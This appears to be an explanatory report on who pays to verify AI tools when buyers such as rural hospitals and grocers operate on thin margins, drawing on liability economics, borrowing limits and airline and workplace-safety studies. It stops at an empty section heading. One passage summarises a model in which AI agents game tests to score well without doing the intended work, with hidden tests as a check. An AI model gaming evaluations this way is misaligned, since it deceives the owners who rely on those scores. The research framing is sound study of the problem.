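# Who pays for verification when AI customers operate on thin margins

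## What verifying an AI tool involves, and who could pay for it

Verifying an AI tool means finding out whether it is accurate, safe and properly set up. This includes testing the tool before anyone relies on it, checking its output, monitoring it over the following months and asking outsiders to examine it. The buyer does much of this work, which takes staff time and money on top of the purchase price. Many buyers, including rural hospitals, nursing homes, grocers, restaurants and trucking firms, keep only a few cents of each dollar they take in. The question is whether such buyers verify too little, and who bears the cost if they do.

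A 40-bed rural hospital that has bought an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, could ask the vendor how it tested the scribe and on what kind of patients. It could run the scribe on its own recorded visits and compare the drafts with notes that its clinicians wrote. It could decide which staff may use the scribe, how long the recordings stay on the vendor's servers and whether the vendor may reuse them. Doctors could read every draft before signing it. Someone could count the errors in a sample of notes each month and after every software update. The hospital could also hire an outside firm to review the whole arrangement. A three-lawyer office with a drafting tool would need nearly the same checks, but it would look for invented citations instead of wrong doses.

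Most of the hospital's list appears in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), by the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry. Their guidance is voluntary and leaves the details to each hospital. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, said "We have no standards" in a news report carried by Scientific American, and added that none existed for comparing the output of AI scribes. A buyer that wants to test a scribe therefore has to design the test as well as run it.

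### Five kinds of verification and what drives their cost

Some verification costs are fixed, and others rise with each use of the tool. If the fixed work costs F a year, each check costs c, and the buyer uses the tool N times a year, the yearly bill is F + cN and the bill per use is F/N + c. As N grows, F/N falls toward zero, but c stays the same.

*Testing before purchase* ranges from questioning the vendor to local evaluation, which is a trial on the buyer's own data and cases. Its cost is fixed per tool, so a trial on 200 recorded visits costs the same whether the doctors then use the scribe for a thousand visits or a hundred thousand. The Joint Commission and the Coalition advise hospitals to ask whether the vendor will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients, which would move part of the bill to the vendor. Some of the testing also need not be repeated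 at every hospital. Hospitals do not each examine every doctor's competence from scratch, because state agencies license doctors, as Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, but no such agency exists for AI.

*Configuration* means the settings that decide what an AI tool can reach, do, store and record. For the scribe, these include encryption, limits on who can open a recording, and a rule that the vendor receives only the data it needs. This too is mostly a fixed cost, with smaller costs when staff leave or the software changes. One setting turns on the audit log, a record of who did what with the tool and when. The log can show that a doctor opened a draft for four seconds before signing it, but not whether the dose in the draft was right.

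*Checking individual outputs* is the part that grows with use. A doctor who spends two minutes checking one draft per patient needs 40 minutes for 20 patients and 80 minutes for 40. Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT Sloan, argues more generally that AI can produce complex work at almost no cost, while the time a person needs to check it stays roughly the same. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) summarises his argument. If so, checking becomes a larger share of a tool's total cost as the tool gets cheaper. However, *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026), a review of the work that remains after hospitals install AI, includes a controlled study from Germany that found no significant increase in the burden of review.

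*Monitoring over time* is meant to detect whether a tool has become less accurate because the patients, the data or the software changed. A hospital can check a sample of outputs rather than every one. To estimate an error rate of about 5 per cent to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, it needs a random sample of roughly 200 notes, and almost the same number whether its doctors produce 5,000 notes a year or 500,000. Monitoring is therefore close to a fixed cost per tool per year, although a large one. Palmieri and colleagues call it perhaps one of the most resource-intensive parts of the guidance. Under the guidance, hospitals should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork, and the hospital, an outside firm or the vendor can do the monitoring.

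In a *third-party audit*, someone other than the vendor or the buyer examines a tool or how it is used. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026), a systematic review of governance frameworks, describes one framework in which these audits can cover performance, privacy, legal compliance, patient safety and the fit with a hospital's other systems. The fee is fixed per examination, and the number of buyers who can share it depends on what is audited. An audit of the scribe as a product is useful to every hospital that might buy it, while an audit of how one hospital set it up is useful mainly to that hospital.

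The financial cost of this work is poorly known. *Hidden labor* concludes that the evidence that such work exists is stronger than the evidence of what it costs. *Paying for clinical AI* (2026) describes an academic health system that offered an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians with no apparent added charge per user, but needed a team of ten for installation, training, support and troubleshooting. Only some of that work counts as verification. At that ratio of one support worker to about 240 clinicians, a hospital with 20 clinicians would need a twelfth of one worker's time, and it could not easily hire someone for so small a role.

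### Operating margin, sector by sector

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. A hospital that takes in $40 million and spends $39.4 million on operations has an operating margin of 1.5 per cent. A thin-margin buyer has a margin of a few per cent or less.

The best US figures for health care come from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Its *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026) gives operating margins for hospitals, while its *Skilled nursing facility services* (2026) gives nursing homes' total margins, which count income from every line of business. For listed companies, Aswath Damodaran compiles NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026). The National Restaurant Association's *New association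 report helps operators gauge their restaurant performance* (2025) reports income before tax. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026) reports operating margins for trucking, and Transport Topics' *Truck operating costs rose 3.4% in 2025, ATRI finds* adds a figure for less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' freight in one trailer. Because these sources use different measures, the rows below are only roughly comparable.

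| US sector | Measure | Margin | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, all | Operating | 6.5% | Fiscal 2024 | MedPAC |
| Hospitals in the most rural counties | Operating | 1.5% | Fiscal 2024 | MedPAC |
| Nursing homes | Total | 2.1% | 2024 | MedPAC |
| Grocers, 15 listed firms | Operating, before tax | 2.3% | Data as of January 2026 | NYU Stern |
| Restaurants, full service | Income before tax, median | 2.8% | 2024 | National Restaurant Association |
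| Restaurants, limited service | Income before tax, median | 4.0% | 2024 | National Restaurant Association |
| Trucking, truckload and refrigerated | Operating | Below 1% | 2025 | ATRI |
| Trucking, less-than-truckload | Operating | 11.6% | 2025 | Transport Topics |
| All listed companies | Operating, before tax | 12.8% | Data as of January 2026 | NYU Stern |

Hospitals' operating margins vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to whether a given buyer is short of money. In fiscal 2024, a quarter of hospitals had margins below −2 per cent and another quarter were above 12 per cent. A hospital with a thin operating margin can still have other money, because the measure leaves out donations and investment income, which exceeded $18 billion across hospitals that year. For nursing homes, the reported margin may understate profit. Many owners hold the building in one company and run the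 home through another, which can shift profit out of the home's accounts and, as MedPAC notes, may also shield the owners from lawsuits.

### Low margin and small size are different things

Some large buyers have thin margins, although small buyers and thin-margin buyers overlap so much that people often treat them as one group. In trucking, for example, ATRI found healthy margins in 2025 only among less-than-truckload carriers and fleets of more than 1,000 trucks. But the listed grocers in the table are large companies, and they keep 2.3 cents of each dollar of sales. Five of the largest nonprofit hospital systems in the country, including Ascension and CommonSpirit, had an average operating margin of 0.3 per cent in the year to June 2025, well below the average for the most rural hospitals.

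The opposite case is the profitable sole practitioner. *Sole Proprietorship Returns, Tax Year 2022* (Dungan and Snyder, 2025) reports that US sole proprietors in professional, scientific and technical services, including lawyers, accountants, engineers and consultants, earned $101.6 billion on receipts of $247.8 billion, a profit of 41 per cent. This overstates their margin because tax returns do not deduct the owner's own pay, and a lawyer who charged her practice a normal salary for her work would show a much lower profit. Even so, she has more room for extra costs than a shopkeeper, since sole proprietors in retail kept only about 6 per cent before deducting their own pay.

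The distinction matters because small size makes fixed verification costs harder to bear, while a thin margin makes per-use costs harder to bear at any size. Suppose a local evaluation costs $100,000. That is a sixth of the year's operating profit for the 40-bed hospital, with its revenue of $40 million and margin of 1.5 per cent, but a negligible share for a grocer with sales of $50 billion and a margin almost as thin. Now suppose that checking outputs costs half a cent per dollar of sales. This takes more than a fifth of the grocer's operating profit, despite its size. A rural hospital is often small and also has a thin margin, so a study that finds it tests less than a big urban hospital cannot show which of the two is responsible.

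### Six possible payers

The buyer is the obvious party to pay for verification, through fees and staff time. The vendor can instead pay for more thorough testing before it sells the tool, and will try to recover the money in its price. A buyer may also compensate a vendor with something other than money. *Paying for clinical AI* describes agreements that give the vendor commercial rights to a hospital's clinical data, so a low bill can hide the value of what the hospital gives up.

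If the buyer can raise its prices, its own customers pay for verification. A grocer can raise prices only as far as its competitors allow. Medicare pays most general hospitals at rates fixed in advance, so a hospital does not receive more for testing its AI scribe carefully. Critical access hospitals, which have 25 beds or fewer, receive payments based on their costs, so taxpayers could cover part of their testing. The hospital in the example has 40 beds, too many to qualify.

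Liability insurers compensate victims and could also pay for inspections that prevent claims, recovering both costs through premiums. Taxpayers pay if a government agency does the testing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses its enforcement on tools that work without a doctor's involvement, and Palmieri and colleagues think the FDA would need a much larger budget to cover all AI in health care. They add that this spending might still save the health system money overall, because thousands of hospitals would not each have to do the same work.

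Finally, when nobody checks an AI tool's output, the burden falls on the people its errors harm. A wrong dose in a patient's note can damage the patient's health, and a law firm's client may lose a case. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody is invoiced for them.

### Two meanings of underinvestment

A buyer can spend too little on verification to serve its own interests, or too little to serve the interests of everyone affected. Suppose a test of the scribe would cost the hospital $50,000 and prevent errors that would do $200,000 of harm to patients, staff and the hospital together. The hospital's gain from the test depends on its borne share, the fraction of the harm that it would itself pay for. With a borne share of 60 per cent, the test saves the hospital $120,000, so skipping it would hurt the hospital itself. With a borne share of 20 per cent, the test saves it only $40,000,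 so the hospital does better by skipping the test, although everyone together does worse. Catalini warns of this second kind of underspending. He expects firms to keep the gains from AI agents that nobody has verified while the risk spreads to others.

The remedies also differ, because better information or a loan might help a hospital that skips verification against its own interest, but neither would persuade a hospital to verify a tool when doing so isn't in its interest.

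The hospital's margin plays no part in this calculation. A $50,000 test that saves $120,000 is worth buying whether the margin is 1 per cent or 20, so anyone who blames thin margins for poor verification has to explain how they change the decision. Hospitals with high margins do test more often, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). The evidence has to show whether buyers of the same size, using similar tools, verify less when their margins are thinner, whether the checks they skip would have been worth the cost to the buyer or only to society, and which of the six payers covers the difference.

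## How a buyer decides how much to check, and where thin margins enter

A buyer that can borrow freely, and that pays for all the harm its AI tool does, should keep spending on checks until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. That rule doesn't include profit, but a thin margin matters when it stops the buyer from borrowing, leaves the buyer unable to pay for a large error, or changes how much the buyer would lose from an error.

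### The decision with ready credit

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 million uses an AI tool to answer 20,000 billing questions a year. The tool gets 1 per cent of them wrong, or 200 answers, and each error does $300 of harm, for a total of $60,000. An employee could review every answer at a cost of $2 each and would catch 80 per cent of the errors. The review would cost $40,000 a year and prevent $48,000 of harm, so it is worth doing if the company pays for all of that harm. If the company pays for half and its customers absorb the rest, the review saves it only $24,000, which is less than the review costs. The company breaks even on the review if it pays for 40/48 of the harm, or about 83 per cent.

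The table shows the result for a company with a 2 per cent margin and one with a 20 per cent margin, before either has paid for errors or review.

| Profit before errors and review | Borne share | Profit without review | Profit with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 100% | −$20,000 | −$12,000 |
| $40,000 | 50% | $10,000 | −$6,000 |
| $400,000 | 100% | $340,000 | $348,000 |
| $400,000 | 50% | $370,000 | $354,000 |

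Review leaves either company $8,000 better off when the borne share is 100 per cent and $16,000 worse off when it is 50 per cent. The thin-margin company makes a loss in three of its four cases and might do better to drop the tool, but if it keeps the tool, it should make the same choice about review as the richer company.

A company can also choose how thorough the review is. Suppose the first dollar spent on each answer catches 45 per cent of the errors, a second catches another 35 per cent and a third catches another 10 per cent. Each of these dollars adds $20,000 a year to the cost of review, and they prevent $27,000, $21,000 and $6,000 of harm respectively. A company that pays for all the harm stops after the second dollar. If it pays for only 80 per cent of the harm, the second dollar saves it just $16,800, so it stops after the first.

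Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, states the same rule in general form. If x is the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and H the harm it does, the total cost is x + p(x)H. This cost is lowest when 1 + p′(x)H = 0, where p′(x) is the change in probability from one more dollar of care. At that point, another dollar of care lowers the expected harm by exactly a dollar. Shavell calls this the efficient level of care, and the formula has no term for revenue or profit.

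A buyer will choose that level on its own only if its expected payment for an error equals the harm. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves this for an employee who decides how carefully to check AI work and pays a fine when an audit finds a defect. If audits find one defect in ten and each defect does $300 of harm, the fine has to be $3,000. The theorem also requires that the fine be collectible, which isn't possible with anyone who lacks the money to pay it.

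### Limits on cash and borrowing

Verification usually costs money before it saves any. If the company in the example pays $40,000 for review at the start of the year and avoids $48,000 of losses by the end, it earns a return of 20 per cent. A company that can borrow at 8 per cent should take the loan and do the review. A company that can't borrow has to compare the review with its other uses for the cash. If a new delivery van would return 35 per cent, it should buy the van first. With $400,000 of profit it can probably pay for both, but with $40,000 it can't.

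*Collateral, Risk Management, and the Distribution of Debt Capacity* (Rampini and Viswanathan, 2010) models this choice for companies that hedge, meaning they arrange protection against future losses, such as those from a rise in fuel prices. In the model, a firm can default on its debts and keep its earnings and part of its equipment, so lenders advance only a fraction of the equipment's resale value. Hedging and ordinary borrowing both use up this limited capacity. A firm with little money of its own also operates at a small scale, where one more dollar of investment earns the most, so it gives up more than a richer firm when it sets money aside for protection. In the model, such firms therefore hedge less, and some do not hedge at all.

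The argument applies at least as strongly to AI verification. A lender can repossess a van and sell it, but it can't recover the hours staff spent reviewing billing answers. So the buyer will often have to pay for verification out of its own cash, even when it could borrow to buy equipment.

The evidence on hedging is mixed. Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan (2014), in *Dynamic risk management*, found that financially constrained airlines hedge less of their fuel costs. But Hommel and Piquard (2025), in *Firms' Foreign Exchange Hedging*, found patterns in Eurozone firms' currency contracts that don't fit the standard models of cash and collateral.

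Thin margins and cash shortages also don't always go together. A large grocer that earns two cents on each dollar of sales may borrow easily, while a new law practice with a high margin may have neither savings nor a willing lender. A buyer that lacks both cash and credit skips checks that would have paid for themselves at a normal interest rate.

### Too few assets to pay for the harm

Shavell mainly studies judgment-proof parties, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

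Suppose the billing tool can also issue refunds and change account details, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a failure that costs customers $1 million. A control costing $3,000 a year, such as a strict limit on what the tool can change, would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so the control is worth buying when everyone's losses are counted. A buyer with at least $1 million in assets would avoid an expected loss of $10,000 a year by installing it. A buyer with $200,000 can lose only that amount, so the control saves it just $2,000 a year and it does better financially by taking the risk. If the failure then happens, its customers are left with $800,000 of losses. A buyer breaks even on the control with assets of $300,000, because a 1 per cent chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $3,000 a year.

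In Shavell's model, a party with very low assets takes no care if it is liable for every accident, however careful it was. Above a certain level of assets, care rises with assets. Low assets reduce care less under negligence rules, which let a careful party escape liability, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money, as reviewing AI output does.

The same buyer has little reason to insure voluntarily. At a fair price, cover for the $1 million loss costs $10,000 a year, and for a buyer with $200,000, about $8,000 of that pays for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies this reasoning to the most advanced AI systems, concludes that only a legal requirement will make judgment-proof firms insure. It adds that firms with considerable assets would be unable to pay only in large catastrophes.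 A national grocer can pay for many $300 billing errors even if its margin is thin.

What matters here is the buyer's assets, which can differ greatly from its annual profit. A company with $40,000 of annual profit may own a building worth $2 million. But a company with thin profits builds up assets more slowly, and some owners keep valuable property out of creditors' reach, for example by having a separate company own a nursing home's building. The vendor may be no better able to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem, because many providers are young companies with limited funds. A buyer that skips checks because it expects to recover losses from such a vendor may collect little.

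### The threat of closure

A buyer that may close soon has less reason to pay for checks whose benefits arrive later. Suppose a local evaluation costs $50,000 and would save the buyer $20,000 a year for four years. Ignoring interest, a buyer certain to stay open would save $80,000. If the buyer has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, the expected saving falls to about $62,000, which still justifies the evaluation. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected saving falls to about $35,000, and the evaluation costs more than it is expected to save.

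Skipping the evaluation does not always harm others, because a hospital that closes stops using its AI scribe, and some of the errors that the evaluation would have prevented never happen. Others are harmed by errors that the hospital makes while it is open but that come to light after it closes. If the scribe leaves a symptom out of a patient's notes and the missed diagnosis emerges three years later, the patient may have nobody to claim against.

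The closest formal analysis, *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), models sellers of AI-assisted work, who pay for access to an AI model and decide how carefully to verify its output. In a numerical example with discount factors of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, the more patient sellers verify more. A seller with a discount factor of 0.75 values a dollar in the next period at 75 cents now. A 25 per cent chance of going out of business before the next period has the same effect on the seller's calculations.

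If an error puts a buyer out of business, the buyer also loses its future profits. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a profit of $40,000 a year that continues indefinitely is worth $400,000 today. That would be enough to justify the $3,000 control in the refund example, even for an owner with no other assets. If the owner expects to close in three years anyway, the remaining profits are worth only about $100,000 and the control isn't worth buying. A company that earns $400,000 a year indefinitely has $4 million at stake, so it has far more reason to protect itself.

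A similar but smaller effect arises when errors drive customers away. Losing a customer who spends $1,000 a year costs a business $50 a year if it keeps five cents of each extra dollar of sales, and $400 if it keeps forty. This margin excludes rent and other costs that stay the same when one customer leaves, so it can be high even if the business's operating margin is thin. When this margin is low, the buyer loses less from a bad reputation and has less reason to verify, even if it can borrow freely.

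### Scarce managerial time

The $2 review in the billing example could be two minutes of work by someone who costs $60 an hour. Reviewing 20,000 answers a year would take about 670 hours, or roughly a third of a full-time job. If only a manager can do it, the cost of those hours is the value of the work the manager would otherwise have done. Each review prevents $2.40 of harm on average, so it stops being worthwhile once the manager's time is worth more than $72 an hour.

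A business with money to spare could hire a checker at $60 an hour and free the manager for other work. A thin-margin business may lack the cash, and a small business of any margin may struggle to find someone for a third of a full-time job. The manager's lack of time therefore adds to the effects of tight finances and small size, and is hard to separate from either.

The person who decides how carefully to check is often an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI tool and check the result, or pass it on without checking. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker weighs the benefit of a correct result against the effort, and a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can change which option is best. In the paper's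 illustrative example, the institution loses twice as much as the worker when a task fails, but gives the worker's effort only 30 per cent of the weight the worker does. The worker can therefore reasonably stop checking at a point where the institution would want more.

Huang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people checked AI output less carefully when they were short of time or had too much to think about. Thin margins could create these conditions by leaving a business with too few staff. This link is a plausible guess, because the paper's model has no variable for an employer's finances.

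### How volume changes the cost of a test

A local evaluation that costs $50,000 adds 5 cents to the cost of each use if the buyer uses the tool a million times, and $2.50 if the buyer uses it 20,000 times. In the billing example, errors cause an average of $3 of harm per answer. The buyer with a million answers therefore gains if the evaluation leads to changes that remove 2 per cent of the errors, while the buyer with 20,000 answers gains only if the changes remove more than 83 per cent.

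This is an effect of size, and it would be the same if both buyers had a margin of 20 per cent. The advantage of size is smaller when the uses differ. A hospital group may need separate evaluations of its scribe for emergency departments, children's clinics and Spanish-speaking patients, and each covers only part of its million uses.

### Why a thin margin could lead to more checking

One bad error can wipe out a thin profit, which may be a reason to check more carefully. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an error that costs the buyer $50,000, and that a $3,000 check would prevent it. The expected loss is $2,500, so a company with $400,000 of profit would skip the check and absorb any loss. For a company with $40,000 of profit, the same loss is more than a year's earnings. If it also forced the company to cancel a project that would have earned $30,000, the full cost would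 be $80,000 and the expected loss $4,000, so this company should buy the check.

Rampini and Viswanathan attribute a well-known version of this argument to Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), who argue that firms that struggle to raise money behave as if they disliked risk and so should protect themselves more. The two sides disagree about what protection displaces. If the firm has already settled its investments, protection mainly prevents a cash shortage later, but if it is still deciding how to use its money, protection takes cash away from investments it could make today. Shavell's model also allows for extra caution, since a party that dislikes risk and has just enough assets to pay for the harm would presumably take more than the efficient level of care.

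Which effect is stronger depends partly on the size of the possible loss. A thin-margin buyer has the most reason to be careful about losses large enough to hurt it badly but small enough that it would have to pay them in full. Once a loss exceeds everything the buyer owns, making it ten times larger doesn't change what the buyer pays. The price of the check matters too. A buyer that is short of cash but afraid of a bad year might turn on every free safety setting and still refuse to pay for a $50,000 evaluation.

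### A model of the verification budget

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model how much firms spend on verifying AI. They define the cost of verifying a task as w × t/S, where w is the wage of the expert who checks it, t is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. They count the whole wait as part of the cost because someone remains responsible for the outcome throughout. Experience helps an expert judge the work sooner, but it also raises the wage. If doubling an expert's experience triples the wage, verification becomes 50 per cent more expensive.

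The firm sets a verification budget, B, which is the most it will pay to verify a task. If verification costs less than B, a person checks the work. If it costs more, the firm may still use AI for the task and leave the output unchecked. Catalini and colleagues assume that the firm chooses B to minimise the sum of its spending on verification and its liability for unverified work:

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

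The symbols have the following meanings:

- C(B) is the firm's total spending on verification.
- ℓ is the price the firm actually pays for each unit of harmful unverified work, through lawsuits, insurance, penalties or lost reputation.
- τ measures how closely the AI's work matches what people intended, from 0 to 1, so 1 − τ is the part that goes wrong.
- L is the amount of work the firm gives to AI.
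- s(B) is the share of that work that the firm can afford to verify.

The best budget, B*, satisfies C′(B*) = ℓ(1 − τ)L s′(B*). The left side is the extra spending from a slightly higher budget. The right side is the liability the firm avoids, where s′(B*) is the resulting increase in the verified share. With 20,000 billing answers, 1 per cent of them wrong and a liability of $300 for each error, ℓ(1 − τ)L is $60,000. Suppose a slightly higher budget adds $1,000 to spending and verifies another 2 per cent of the answers. The firm avoids $1,200 of liability, so it should raise the budget. If it pays for only half the harm, it avoids $600, which is less than the extra spending, so it should not raise the budget.

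B* therefore rises when firms pay more for their errors and falls when the AI is better aligned. If ℓ falls to zero, the budget drops to the lowest feasible level. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini argued that standard incident reports and auditable logs would make it possible to price the risks of AI, making them a concrete cost for the firms that deploy it.

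B* also rises with L, but this result depends on the model's assumption that C(B) doesn't grow with the amount of AI work. Verification is then a fixed expense that a busier firm can spread over more work. In the billing example, however, each review costs $2, so going from 20,000 answers to 40,000 doubles both the harm and the cost of checking, and the case for review gets no stronger. The result therefore fits a local evaluation much better than it fits checking individual outputs.

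The model has no variable for margin. The firm maximises its expected profit, with no limit on what it can borrow, no cap on what it can pay in damages and no risk of closing early. Two firms that face the same costs and liability therefore choose the same B*, even if one keeps one cent of each dollar of revenue and the other keeps twenty. The model could be extended to include tight finances. A borrowing limit would make each dollar of verification more costly to the firm, which raises the left side of the condition, and a shortage of assets would reduce ℓ on the right. Catalini and colleagues say they have only sketched their extensions, including the condition for B*, and will give a full formal treatment in an updated version.

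The simplified condition also leaves out a benefit of verification. In the fuller statement of the firm's profit, verified work adds to the output the firm sells, so a higher budget can increase revenue as well as reduce liability. A law firm whose clients pay extra for carefully checked contracts would want a larger budget than the simplified condition implies.

### Free-riding on other buyers' checks

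One buyer's verification can help others. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI scribe, and a $50,000 test by any one of them would reveal a fault that does $20,000 of harm at each hospital. If the results became public, the test would prevent $200,000 of harm. But a hospital that pays for the test alone saves only $20,000, even if it bears the full cost of harm to its own patients. Each hospital does better to wait for another to pay, so the test may never happen.

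In Catalini and colleagues' model of this problem, each firm's checking adds to shared tools, precedents and knowledge about safety, which makes verification easier throughout the economy. The firm pays the full cost of its effort but considers only a fraction, ϑ, of the harm that unverified AI does to society. It stops when the cost of a little more effort equals ϑ times its benefit to society. If ϑ is below 1, firms together do less verification than would be best for everyone, and as ϑ approaches zero, so does their effort.

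Ordinary liability would not raise ϑ to 1. A hospital that pays for every error in its own patients' notes still has no reason to count the errors its test could have prevented at the other nine hospitals. Free-riding can therefore persist even when each buyer's borne share is 100 per cent. Free-riding also doesn't depend on thin margins, because a rich hospital gains as much as a poor one from waiting for someone else to pay.

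However, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, shows that firms do not always buy too little verification. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it to earn good scores on tests without doing the work their owners want. Owners can pay for measures that make this harder, such as hidden tests. If one firm does so, its AI does more useful work and the firm needs more staff to work alongside it. If every firm does so, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Each owner then gains less than expected, and the AI agents have less reason to do useful work because it is less profitable.

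Each owner ignores this effect on wages, so owners as a group can buy too much verification. When misbehaving AI also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, more verification protects everyone, so owners could be buying too much or too little overall. Even so, Pinter finds that people would be better off if firms together moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

The firms in Pinter's model are identical, so it can't show whether firms with thinner margins verify less. The wage effect also depends on a large part of the economy changing its behaviour at once. If ten hospitals shared one test of a scribe, they would barely affect wages but would still save far more than the test cost.

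## What other industries show about tight finances and spending on quality

In theory, a thin margin could make a buyer check less or more. Economists have studied a similar choice in airlines, factories, mines and supermarkets, where records of accidents, injuries and empty shelves go back decades. Most of their studies find that quality falls when a company is short of money, though the effects are usually modest. Some find the opposite, and those exceptions help show which kinds of checking depend on cash.

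Comparing rich and poor companies can't show whether tight finances cause companies to spend less on quality. A badly run company may both lose money and injure its workers, and a small company may have low profits and old equipment for the same reasons. The better studies therefore follow each company over time, or use an outside event that changed how much cash a company had without changing its work.

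### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Because accidents themselves cost money, she used each airline's margin from the previous year. She controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, the share of international flights, conditions in Alaska and industry-wide changes in safety.

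An airline profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. However, when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the estimated effect was larger and more precise. This is evidence against the idea that some airlines simply have good managers who produce both profits and safety.

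The effect also depended on the airline's size. Among the smaller airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 per cent fewer accidents, while the largest showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to be certain of that difference, so Rose also counted incidents, which are dangerous events that don't cause serious harm. At 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986, one extra point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 2 to 3 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report, so the incident figures are less reliable than the accident figures.

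Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US air safety, may watch them more closely. Even the small airlines in her data were large companies by most standards, because the data excluded commuter airlines and most regional ones. If AI buyers behave similarly, a thin margin would matter more at a rural hospital than at a national grocer.

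According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. This partly conflicts with Rose, whose results imply that an airline becomes less safe as its profits fall further below their usual level. Airlines close to their targets may have been less safe because their managers had the most to gain from a small saving. If so, a thin margin isn't dangerous in itself, because an airline that earns 2 per cent every year could be as close to its target as one that earns 15 per cent every year.

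### Workplace injuries and sudden changes in cash

The strongest evidence that cash itself matters comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which matched government injury records from individual US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the listed companies that owned them. Small size can't explain much of the result, because all the companies were listed and the analysis controlled for their assets.

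They began with ordinary differences between companies. Workplaces whose owners had more cash flow had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years. Something else about the richer companies may therefore have kept their workers safer. The link with debt survived the same test. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries were 5.6 per cent higher the next year. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely companies typically differ.)

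Cohn and Wardlaw then used three events that changed some companies' cash but had little effect on others'. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. In 2007 and 2008 credit became scarce, which hurt companies that had to replace loans falling due. The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers more money to spend on their other businesses. For each event, they matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

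| Event | Affected workplaces | Injury rate, per standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | Owner had foreign profits | 8.7% lower with more cash | Assumes that all the foreign profits became available at home |
| Financial crisis | Owner had a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% higher with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% lower with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

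These percentages correspond to large changes in cash. One standard deviation of yearly cash flow was 14.6 cents per dollar of assets, or $1.46 million for a company with $10 million in assets. The tax holiday brought in about 4 cents per dollar of assets, and the injury rate fell by about 2.4 per cent. For the crisis, the coefficient and shock size in the paper's text imply a figure closer to 9 per cent than to 11.9 per cent.

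Each experiment has a plausible flaw, but the three events affected largely different companies, so a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern three times. The effects of the tax holiday and the oil price were also stronger in companies with more debt, as one would expect if a shortage of funds held back safety.

The cuts may have hurt the companies as well as their workers. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value, relative to its assets, was 6.1 per cent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. If the injuries caused the lower value, companies short of cash were skipping safety work that would have paid for itself. Cohn and Wardlaw caution that poor management could explain both the injuries and the lower value.

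Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more control over the business. The resulting pressure to cut costs made work less safe for rank-and-file employees. A buyer with a thin margin but no debt would not face this pressure from lenders.

Cohn and Wardlaw, however, cite earlier work by Filer and Golbe, who found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Their sample was small, and they counted violations rather than injuries. A company can skimp on training or maintenance in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule.

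### Cases where more money went with less care

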